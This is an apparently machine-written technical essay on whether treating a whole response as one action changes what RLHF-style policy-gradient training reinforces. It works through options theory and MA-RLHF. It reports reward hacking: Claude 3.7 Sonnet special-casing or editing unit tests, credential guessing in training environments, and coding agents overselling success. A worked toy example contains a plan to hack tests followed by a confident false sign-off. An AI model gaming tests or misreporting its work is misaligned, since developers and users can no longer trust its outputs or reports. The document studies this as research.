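# Does Treating a Whole Response as One Action Change What Preference Training Reinforces?

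## How a score on a whole response becomes an update to the model

Preference training is a late stage in training a large language model, which by then can already continue a text fluently and follow instructions. Developers have the model write responses to many prompts, get a score for each response, and adjust the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human judgements. A newer method uses automatic checks instead, such as running the code the model wrote, and updates the model in much the same way.

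In both versions, the score usually applies to the whole response, although the model writes the response in small pieces. Some researchers treat the whole response as one action, while others treat each piece, or a run of pieces, as a separate action. Whether that choice changes what training reinforces depends on how a single score is turned into an update.

### Tokens and policies

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. From the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model computes again. The response ends when the draw yields a special end-of-sequence token. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ is the response, the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,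 so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ means the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers. $\pi$ stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A language model is also a policy, and its situation is the text so far. Unlike the thermostat, which receives rewards as it runs, a language model typically receives only one, at the end of the response.

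### Where the score comes from

There is no formula for how good an answer is. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is hard to define and measure in many applications, and that hand-designed measures often reward behaviour that only tends to accompany success. RLHF instead has an annotator read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect many such pairs and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities.

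The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in detail, assumes that the annotator prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ with probability

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap enters the formula, so one could add 100 to every score without changing a single prediction. A score from a reward model therefore means something only next to the scores of other responses. The annotator also compared two whole texts, and nothing in the data marks the sentence that tipped the choice. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly.)

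For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring. Lambert's example is a request for a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three unit tests, small automatic checks of the code, verify that `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1 and `fib(10)` is 55. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

### Reward hacking

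Both kinds of score are proxies for what developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true objective, which training never observes, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy that training uses. They say reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts probability towards outputs that do well on $\tilde r$ and badly on $r^*$. Here, a single response counts as reward hacking if the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the intended task. The three Fibonacci tests have such a flaw, because a function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs, and nonsense for all others, would score 1, the same as a correct function.

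Something very similar happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the model's February 2025 system card (a developer's published account of its testing), Anthropic reported that when the model worked as a coding agent, it occasionally returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution. Sometimes it edited the tests to match its own output. It typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging, and added a special case only after repeated failures, often with a code comment that labelled it as one. Conflicting test cases were one of the usual triggers. Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts.

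Lambert's view that models are robust to over-optimization in domains where a program can check the answer looks too optimistic for unit tests. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists illegitimate ways for a coding agent to produce a patch that passes, including retrieving the original fix, editing the tests and overfitting to the visible tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, grades some tasks on altered versions of public test suites because an agent could otherwise hard-code the published answers.

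Scores for style also go wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to give the whole output a higher score if it contained "goblin" or "gremlin" than outputs for the same problem with neither word.

Reward hacking persists, though the trend is unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating in training environments is at or near the lowest of any recent model. It also reports that some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that the habit carried over to other environments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence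 Research Institute, finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. But Rogero regards it as "almost tautologically true" that training strengthens successful hacks, and the update rule shows why.

### The policy-gradient rule

The rule at the root of most of these methods fits in a sentence: sample a response, then raise its log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. If the reward is below the baseline, the same step lowers the log-probability. In symbols, following the language-model version of the old REINFORCE algorithm in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),

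$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,\bigl(R(x,y) - b(x)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward. The baseline $b(x)$ is a typical reward for this prompt, such as the average over other responses to it. Their difference estimates the advantage, which is how much higher this response's reward is than the average for the same prompt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability fastest. The small positive number $\alpha$ sets the step size.

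The form of the rule follows from the goal. A developer wants to increase the expected reward $J(\theta)$, which for one prompt is the sum over all possible responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$ and get

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

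The right-hand side is an average over responses sampled from the model, so a developer can estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient for that response, and taking the mean.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient. The baseline's contribution is $b(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. This argument requires a baseline that does not depend on the response being scored. Suppose that a quarter of the responses to some prompt pass a test. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the log-probability of each pass with weight 1 and gives each failure weight 0. With a baseline of 0.25, it pushes passes up with weight 0.75 and failures down with weight 0.25. The two versions agree when averaged over many samples,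 but the version with the baseline is usually less noisy over the few samples used in one update.

Working systems add refinements such as the KL penalty, which penalizes moving the model's output distribution away from that of a fixed reference model. The core update stays the same, and the reward enters it only as a number. The correct Fibonacci function and the hard-coded one both score 1, so with the same baseline, both responses get the same positive weight.

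### One number for hundreds of tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the rule also reads

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \,\bigl(R(x,y) - b(x)\bigr) \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

One shared factor multiplies each token's gradient, so a comma gets the same factor as the token that decided the outcome. The credit assignment problem is to find out which actions produced a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the simple rule does not fully solve this problem at the level of tokens.

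The problem is severe because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information and responses can be very long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of work on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for easy school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more. In such a long response, one wrong tool call near the start gets the same penalty as dozens of sound steps after it. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses.

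According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), many reinforcement learning methods start by assuming that the actions nearest in time to a reward caused it. This is reasonable for a thermostat but less so for a written response, where the last words are nearest to the score and may not have contributed to it.

Zhang defines the responsibility of a piece of text more exactly, as the difference in expected reward between continuing from the point just before it with the actual text and continuing with a substitute. The definition has to specify how to pick the substitute and what policy writes the rest of the response. Different choices give different answers, so a token has no single "true" credit until both are specified. Measuring the difference also takes repeated continuations from the same point, whereas ordinary training may sample each response once and never restart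 from the middle.

### A coding response in three parts

A small example makes the problem concrete enough to calculate with. A model receives a coding task on which honest attempts fail, perhaps because two of the tests conflict, and only special-casing the tests passes them. The response has three parts, in this order:

1. A plan to special-case the tests appears with probability 0.2.
2. The hack, the special-casing code itself, follows with probability 0.6 after the plan and 0.1 without it.
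3. A confident sign-off, which declares that the solution works, follows with probability 0.9 after a hack and 0.5 otherwise.

The reward is 1 if the hack occurs and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

| Plan | Hack | Sign-off | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.108 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.012 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.040 | 0 |
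| yes | no | no | 0.040 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.072 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0.008 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 0.360 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0.360 | 0 |

The probabilities are invented, but real transcripts contain similar parts. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. That rationale corresponds roughly to the plan here. Rogero also cites an analysis by Transluce, a research group, which found that coding agents often oversold their success to users, as the sign-off does here.

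Each part is a span, a run of consecutive tokens in the response. The hack span produces the reward. The plan produces no reward by itself but raises the chance of a hack from 0.1 to 0.6. The sign-off is an incidental span that appears in 90% of rewarded responses but has no effect on the reward, which the code before it has already determined. The training algorithm receives the finished text and a single 1 or 0. The question is which of the three parts training will reinforce.

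## The response, the token or the span as the action

To calculate what training will reinforce, a researcher first has to define what counts as an action. A reinforcement learning problem also has rewards, states (the situations in which the policy acts) and a transition rule, which gives the next state. Researchers commonly fit a written response into this scheme in one of three ways.

### Three descriptions of one response

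In the whole-response formulation, the state is the prompt $x$, the action is the complete response $y$, and the reward is $R(x,y)$. There is no next state because, as Lambert notes, the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the response. Researchers call this kind of one-step problem a contextual bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler picks a lever and gets a payout, and the choice does not affect later rounds. "Contextual" means that some information is available before the choice, which here is the prompt.

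In the token formulation, each token is an action. Han and Hu (2026) define this formulation in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The reward is $R(x,y)$ for the end-of-sequence token and zero for every other token. After the end-of-sequence token, the process stays in a final state that gives no further reward. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Text satisfies this condition trivially because the current state already contains everything earlier.

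Both formulations have the same objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r(s_t, y_t)\Bigr].$$

In the sum on the right, only the reward for the last token can be nonzero, so a policy that is best under one description is also best under the other.

Many MDPs also have a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Han and Hu do not discount rewards, and Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a reward of 1 at the end of a 500-token response would count for less than 0.01 at the first token, and there is no reason to think the opening of a response matters so little.

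The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward. In the coding example, the value is 0.2 at the prompt. It rises to 0.6 if the model writes the plan to special-case the tests and falls to 0.1 if it does not. Once the hack is in place, the value is 1 whatever sign-off the model writes.

The span formulation lies between the response and token formulations. Each action is a span of $k$ tokens, and $k$ can vary between actions. This makes it a semi-Markov decision process (semi-MDP), in which actions can take different amounts of time.

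| | Contextual bandit | Token MDP | Span semi-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt plus the text so far | The prompt plus the text so far, at the start of a span |
| Action | The complete response | One token | A span of $k$ tokens |
| Transition | None | Append the token | Append the span, and $k$ steps pass |
| Reward | $R(x,y)$ | $R(x,y)$ at the end-of-sequence token, otherwise 0 | $R(x,y)$ for the span that ends the response, otherwise 0 |

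The coding response is one action in the bandit. In the token MDP, each token is an action, so the response has perhaps several hundred. In the semi-MDP, each span is an action, so the response has three if the spans are the plan, the hack and the sign-off.

### Options

The theory of semi-MDPs treats a long action as a sealed unit. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, opened it up. They defined an option, a way of acting over several steps, by three components:

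- an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, the states in which the option may start;
- an internal policy $\pi$, which picks the single-step actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy $\mu$, called the "chooser" below, then picks the next option. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

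The value of a state under the chooser $\mu$ obeys the equation

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k}\, V^{\mu}(s_{t+k})\bigr],$$

where $k$ is the number of steps for which the first option runs. In an ordinary MDP the value of the next state is multiplied by $\gamma$. Here the factor is $\gamma^k$, so a slow option has to lead somewhere better than a fast one to be worth as much. For text with $\gamma = 1$ the factor is always 1. Elapsed time drops out of the equation, and the semi-MDP becomes an MDP with bigger actions.

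Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-MDP if the chooser selects only among those options and runs each one until it stops. This is because the starting state and the option together determine the probabilities of everything that happens until the option stops. They therefore determine the expected reward and the distributions of the next state and the duration, which are all that a semi-MDP requires. But if the options' internal policies change during learning, these quantities change too, and the chooser faces a different problem each time.

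Options were meant to make planning and learning faster. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where each step went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. When they planned a route to a hallway goal using single steps, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. They then supplied eight options, each of which walked from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways, and every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the task, and the planner needed single steps as well. Options can speed up planning and learning, but they don't improve the best achievable result, because single steps can always do as well eventually.

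### Why options and macro-actions coincide for text

A macro-action is a fixed sequence of moves, such as "up, up, left", while an option can respond to the result of each move. In the four rooms, a fixed sequence of three moves goes entirely to plan with probability $(2/3)^3$, about 30%. The hallway option does much better because its policy picks each move based on the cell where the last one ended.

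When a language model writes a single response, the next state is always the old text plus the token it draws. If it draws "return", the next state is the old text plus "return". The only uncertainty within a span is therefore which tokens the model will draw, and the model's own probabilities describe that completely. The text would have exactly the same distribution if the whole span were drawn at the start, with a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities, and then written out without checking the text along the way. An option on text is thus equivalent to a random draw from a list of macro-actions, and the list has one entry if the option's internal policy is deterministic.

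The model still conditions every token on all the text before it, so calling a response one action does not commit the model to anything in advance.

### One option, trained from the inside

The analogy with options theory fits less well for learning. In the four-rooms example, the chooser learns which hallway option to pick, and the options stay as the researchers wrote them. Preference training has only one option, "answer the prompt", which can start at any prompt, uses the language model as its internal policy, and stops at the end-of-sequence token. With only one option, the chooser has nothing to learn, so training changes only the option's internal policy.

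The bandit description instead treats every possible response as a separate macro-action and the model as the chooser. It covers every text the model could write, but there are far too many for the model to store a separate probability for each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ different spans of five tokens. The model computes a span's probability from the probabilities of its tokens, and training can change the span's probability only by changing the token probabilities. Picking whole phrases in one step requires a different kind of model, such as the one in *Flow of Spans* (2026), which samples from a changing vocabulary of single words and multi-word phrases.

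Options theory does include methods for learning inside an option. Sutton and colleagues introduced intra-option learning, which updates its estimates after every step instead of waiting for the option to stop. One step can update the estimates for several options if they would all have taken the same action. In the four rooms, this method learned where the options led and what rewards they collected considerably faster than methods that recorded only the start and end of each run, but it did not change the options' policies.

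Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, derived a way to train those policies together with the stopping rules and the chooser. For the parameters $\theta$ of the internal policies, the gradient of the expected return is

$$\sum_{s,\omega} d(s,\omega)\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\omega(\cdot \mid s)}\bigl[Q(s,\omega,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

Here $\omega$ is an option with internal policy $\pi_\omega$, $d(s,\omega)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ while running that option, and $Q(s,\omega,a)$ is the expected return after taking the single-step action $a$ there. Some earlier methods gave each option its own subgoal. This gradient instead measures how a small change to an option's internal policy affects the return of the whole task. Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms by moving the goal after 1,000 episodes.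 Their agent recovered faster than one that used only single-step actions.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) points out that the gradient for the internal policies has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, except that the state also includes which option is running. If there is only one option, that addition carries no information, and the gradient is just the policy gradient of the token MDP. So even under the theory made for long actions, a single long action is trained one token at a time.

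A second theorem by Bacon and colleagues concerns the stopping rule. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies the option-critic to networks made of many specialised sub-networks, explains that the update makes stopping less likely when the running option is worth more than switching to a new one. But if there is only one option and it stops halfway through a response, the chooser can only restart it, and the model carries on as before. Stopping and continuing are then worth the same, so the gradient is zero, and the reward contains no information about where to divide the response into spans.

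Reward alone tends not to preserve long actions, even when there are several options to choose from. According to *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017), options trained only for return tend to disappear in the long run because single-step actions can solve any MDP. One remedy adds a "deliberation cost", a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before it takes over. Span boundaries in preference training also need a source other than reward, and so far researchers have mostly chosen a rule to set them.

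### Turns as actions

Language models increasingly work over many turns. A coding agent, for example, writes a command, receives the output, writes another command, and may get its only reward after dozens of such exchanges. Here, each message from the model is one response, and the text between responses comes from a tool or a user.

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn as one action. A single-turn task is then a contextual bandit, and a multi-turn task is an MDP in which the next state depends on a reply that the model does not control. In the token formulation, appending a token is still deterministic within a turn, but between turns the state gains text that the model did not write and could not predict with certainty.

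At this scale, options and macro-actions differ again. A macro-action would be a list of commands fixed in advance, whereas an option lets the model run the tests, read the result and then decide what to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of special-casing tests mainly after repeated failures is behaviour of the option kind, since no fixed list of commands could reproduce it.

Committing to a long action can also lead to worse results. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses a plane by heading for one landmark after another. Going all the way to each landmark took 600 steps. Letting the agent abandon an option as soon as another looked better cut the trip to 474 steps, and the best possible route took 425. They proved that interrupting an option in this way never lowers the expected return.

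One can still treat a whole multi-turn episode as a single action, as long as the calculation separates the model's text from the replies it receives. The probability of the episode is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the replies. The replies' probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, and the update applies only to tokens that the model wrote. Discounting is also easier to defend in this setting. Lambert suggests that it may become relevant again for agents because tool calls are distinct decisions with different long-term consequences. The discount factor $\gamma^k$ would then matter, and a developer would have to decide whether $k$ counts turns or tokens.

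Hu and colleagues argue that moving to several turns also breaks convergence guarantees. Of the common algorithms they compared, none is guaranteed to converge to the best policy over several turns without training a separate network to predict value. Their own method treats each turn as a separate bandit problem and updates the turns in reverse order, so each turn is improved given the already improved turns after it. Its scores, averaged over the multi-turn tool-use benchmarks AppWorld and BFCL v4, were 43% to 55% higher in relative terms than those of existing algorithms for Qwen3-14B, and 24% to 42% higher for Qwen2.5-14B. These gains do not isolate the effect of treating turns as actions, because the method also changes the order of the updates, and Hu and colleagues found that the reverse order worked best.

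### MA-RLHF

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the span formulation most directly, in *MA-RLHF*. "MA" stands for macro action, a term they use interchangeably with "option". They trained models with spans of different lengths $n$, from single tokens ($n = 1$) to the whole response ($n = \infty$). Their reasons were partly linguistic, since "Big Apple" means New York City only when the two words are read together. They also argued that longer actions put fewer steps between a decision and its reward, which should make credit assignment easier.

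The model still writes one token at a time from its usual vocabulary. Only afterwards, for the update, does a rule divide the response into spans. Chai and colleagues tried four rules:

- **Fixed length.** Every span has $n$ tokens. This was the default.
- **Random length.** The lengths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 in shuffled order.
- **Parsing.** A parser builds the grammatical tree of the response, and the rule cuts it into phrases of up to about five tokens.
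- **Perplexity.** A span continues as long as each new token lowers its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model.

These are termination conditions only in a loose sense. The parsing rule uses the parse tree of the complete text to determine where a span in the middle ends, whereas an option's termination condition can depend only on what has happened so far.

#### How the spans enter the update

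Chai and colleagues started from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Alongside the language model, PPO trains a critic, a network that predicts the expected reward from each point in the text. PPO computes advantages from these predictions and the actual rewards, and it limits updates that would change an action's probability too much. It measures that change with the importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it.

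MA-RLHF gives each span one value, one advantage and, on paper, one ratio. The value is the average of the critic's predictions over the tokens in the span. Every token in the span receives the same advantage. The ratio for a span $\omega$ that starts in state $s$ is the product of its tokens' ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\omega \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\omega \mid s)} = \prod_{t \in \omega} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

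However, the code in their appendix computes and clips a separate ratio for each token, and tokens in a span share only the advantage. If the experiments ran on that code, they tested shared advantages, not shared ratios.

A baseline should not depend on the response being scored, but the averaged value does, because it includes the critic's predictions from partway through the span, which depend on the tokens already generated. In the coding example with $n = \infty$, a perfect critic and three parts of equal length, a response with the plan and the hack has values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 before the three parts. These average 0.6, so the advantage is 0.4. A response with the hack but no plan has values of 0.2, 0.1 and 1, which average 0.43, so the advantage is 0.57. An ordinary baseline of 0.2 would give both responses the same advantage, 0.8. So MA-RLHF with $n = \infty$ is not simply the bandit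 version of the policy-gradient rule.

Span length also affects the advantages that PPO computes. Chai and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, but their advantage formula also has a parameter $\lambda = 0.95$, which reduces the weight of later prediction errors by 5% per step. A typical summary in their data is 35 tokens long. With single tokens as actions, the critic's prediction error at the last step enters the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{34}$, or about 0.17. With five-token spans, the summary has only seven steps, so the weight is $0.95^{6}$, or about 0.74. If the whole summary is one span, the weight is 1. With a perfect critic, this would make no difference on average. With an imperfect critic, longer spans let the final score influence early tokens much more directly. This could explain part of their benefit, though the experiments do not separate it from other causes.

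#### Results against ordinary PPO

Chai and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2, 7 and 27 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The text tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), holding helpful and harmless conversations (HH-RLHF) and answering questions (WebGPT). The researchers also trained two CodeGemma models on programming problems from the APPS dataset, with a reward based on compiling the code and running tests.

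MA-RLHF beat ordinary PPO on all four tasks. On summaries, the average reward-model score rose from 0.84 to 1.41 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 1.90 to 2.47 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and MA-RLHF reached PPO's final score in roughly half the training time. Human judges preferred its summaries to PPO's 74% of the time for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. The gains on WebGPT were tiny. On APPS, the larger model solved 9.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 7.0% under PPO.

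Chai and colleagues also express the reward-model gains as percentages, such as 30% for summaries from the 7-billion-parameter model. Those percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The win rates and the share of problems solved do not have an arbitrary zero point.

#### How long should a span be?

Chai and colleagues then compared $n = 1$, 3, 5, 10 and $\infty$ on summaries and conversations. Every length above 1 got a higher reward-model score than single tokens, but the best length depended on the task and the judge. The reward-model score was highest for summaries when the whole response was one action ($n = \infty$) and for conversations at $n = 10$. When GPT-4 judged the summaries for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, $n = 5$ had the best overall balance. Chai and colleagues conclude that moderate lengths offer the best trade-off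 and that treating the whole response as one action sacrifices fine-grained control.

Another MA-RLHF experiment gave results that are hard to explain by the length of the action alone. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which also treats the whole response as one action. RLOO has no critic. It sampled four responses to each prompt and used the average reward of the other three as the baseline for each one. On summaries, RLOO scored 0.81, about the same as token-level PPO at 0.83, while MA-RLHF scored 1.40 with $n = 5$ and higher still with $n = \infty$. RLOO and MA-RLHF with $n = \infty$ both treat the whole response as one action, yet their scores were far apart, so something else must have made the difference, such as the critic, the baseline or the tuning. RLOO's settings were mostly carried over from PPO, so better tuning might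 have narrowed the gap. Still, the result is consistent with the mathematics, in which the choice of action alone doesn't change the expected update.

#### Was the reward model over-optimized?

The split between the reward model and GPT-4 on summaries looks like over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the proxy score after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Perhaps $n = \infty$ raised the score most effectively, and some of the extra score came from flaws in the reward model. Chai and colleagues print a summary at every length for only one sample post, about an overweight cat, and it gives this reading a little support. The $n = \infty$ summary is a single sentence of 74 words, and it says that the owner's other cat has the same age and weight, which the post contradicts. But the summary from ordinary PPO also contains a false statement, and a single post is weak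 evidence.

The evaluation is too limited to settle the matter. Reward-model scores came from 2,000 summaries, but GPT-4 judged only 50. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points either way. GPT-4 also may not have been the better judge. It agreed with human judges on 58% of summary comparisons for the 2-billion model and 64% for the 7-billion model, whereas the reward model agreed with them on 76% and 74%. The human judges compared only MA-RLHF with PPO, not one span length with another. GPT-4 also applied separate criteria, including a penalty for redundant detail, so it could disagree with the reward model even if neither summary exploited a flaw.

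A convincing case would need a count of exploits at each span length, or quality ratings that fall during training while the reward keeps rising. Chai and colleagues found reward hacking on WebGPT. Towards the end of training, the model began repeating tokens, which inflated its score, and they stopped the runs early. They did not report whether this happened more with long spans than with short ones.

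## Why the choice of action alone leaves the expected update unchanged

MA-RLHF changed what counts as an action and several other parts of the algorithm at once, so its results cannot isolate the effect of redefining the action. A short derivation can isolate that effect by comparing the simplest policy-gradient update under each definition.

### One final reward gives identical updates

In the whole-response formulation, the update for a sampled response has a single term:

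$$g_{\text{response}} = R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

In the token formulation, each token's gradient gets its own weight, the return-to-go $G_t$, which is the sum of the rewards from that token onward:

$$g_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{L} r_k.$$

The sum leaves out earlier rewards because a token cannot affect a reward that came before it.

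Now suppose that the only reward is $R(x,y)$ at the end-of-sequence token. For the first token of a 500-token response, the return-to-go is 499 zeros plus $R$. For the last token it is just $R$. So $G_t = R$ at every position, and $R$ comes out of the sum:

$$g_{\text{token}} = R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = g_{\text{response}}.$$

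The middle step uses only the fact that a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It involves no averaging, so for each response the two formulas give the same value for every model parameter. They therefore have the same mean and the same noise. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, goes through the same steps and concludes that with one reward at the end, it doesn't matter whether the problem is called single-step or multi-step.

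### Baselines change the noise and not the mean

Most developers subtract a baseline from the reward before using it as the weight. The whole-response formulation suggests one baseline per prompt, while in the token formulation the baseline $b(s_t)$ can change as the text grows.

The mean stays the same in both cases. Fix the text so far and average over the next token, with $v$ running over the vocabulary:

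$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\bigl[b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\bigr] = b(s_t) \sum_{v} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline's contribution averages zero at every position, so its total contribution also averages zero. In the coding example, one researcher could subtract 0.2 at every position, and another could subtract 0.2 at the prompt, 0.6 after the plan and 1 after the hack. Their updates would differ for almost every response but have the same average.

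The proof needs a baseline that the current token cannot influence. Using the response's own reward as its baseline would be an extreme violation and would make every update zero. A milder violation is very common. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, including the reward of the response being scored. Han and Hu show that this only shrinks the expected update by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ compared with leaving that response out, where $G$ is now the number of responses. With four responses, the expected update is three quarters as long and points in the same direction, so a larger step size compensates.

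The result applies to the Dr. GRPO variant. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to prompts where almost all responses pass or almost all fail. This changes the objective, but it multiplies the contribution of every token of every response in the group by the same number, so it affects the token and whole-response formulations in the same way.

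### Any division into spans

The same argument covers everything between one token and one response. Mao, Dong and Dou (2025), in *GPG*, state it as the Generalized Policy Gradient theorem. Cut a response into $K$ consecutive spans $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_K$, and let $s_i$ be the prompt plus all the text before span $i$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Phi_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\omega_i \mid s_i)\Bigr],$$

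where the weight $\Phi_i$ can be the total reward or one of its usual replacements, such as return-to-go minus a baseline. The proof starts from the expected reward, as in the derivation of the basic rule. It then drops the transitions, which have probability 1 for text and so add nothing to the log-probability, and groups the remaining token terms by span. With $K = L$ the formula is the token update, and with $K = 1$ it is the whole-response update.

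If every span is weighted by the same total reward, the cuts can go anywhere, even if they are chosen after reading the finished response, because they only group the terms of a sum. Giving each span its own baseline requires more care. Under MA-RLHF's perplexity rule, for example, an improbable token starts a new span and a probable one joins the current span, so the token's identity would determine which baseline it got, and the proof above would fail. Separate baselines are safe if the text before each cut is enough to determine where it falls.

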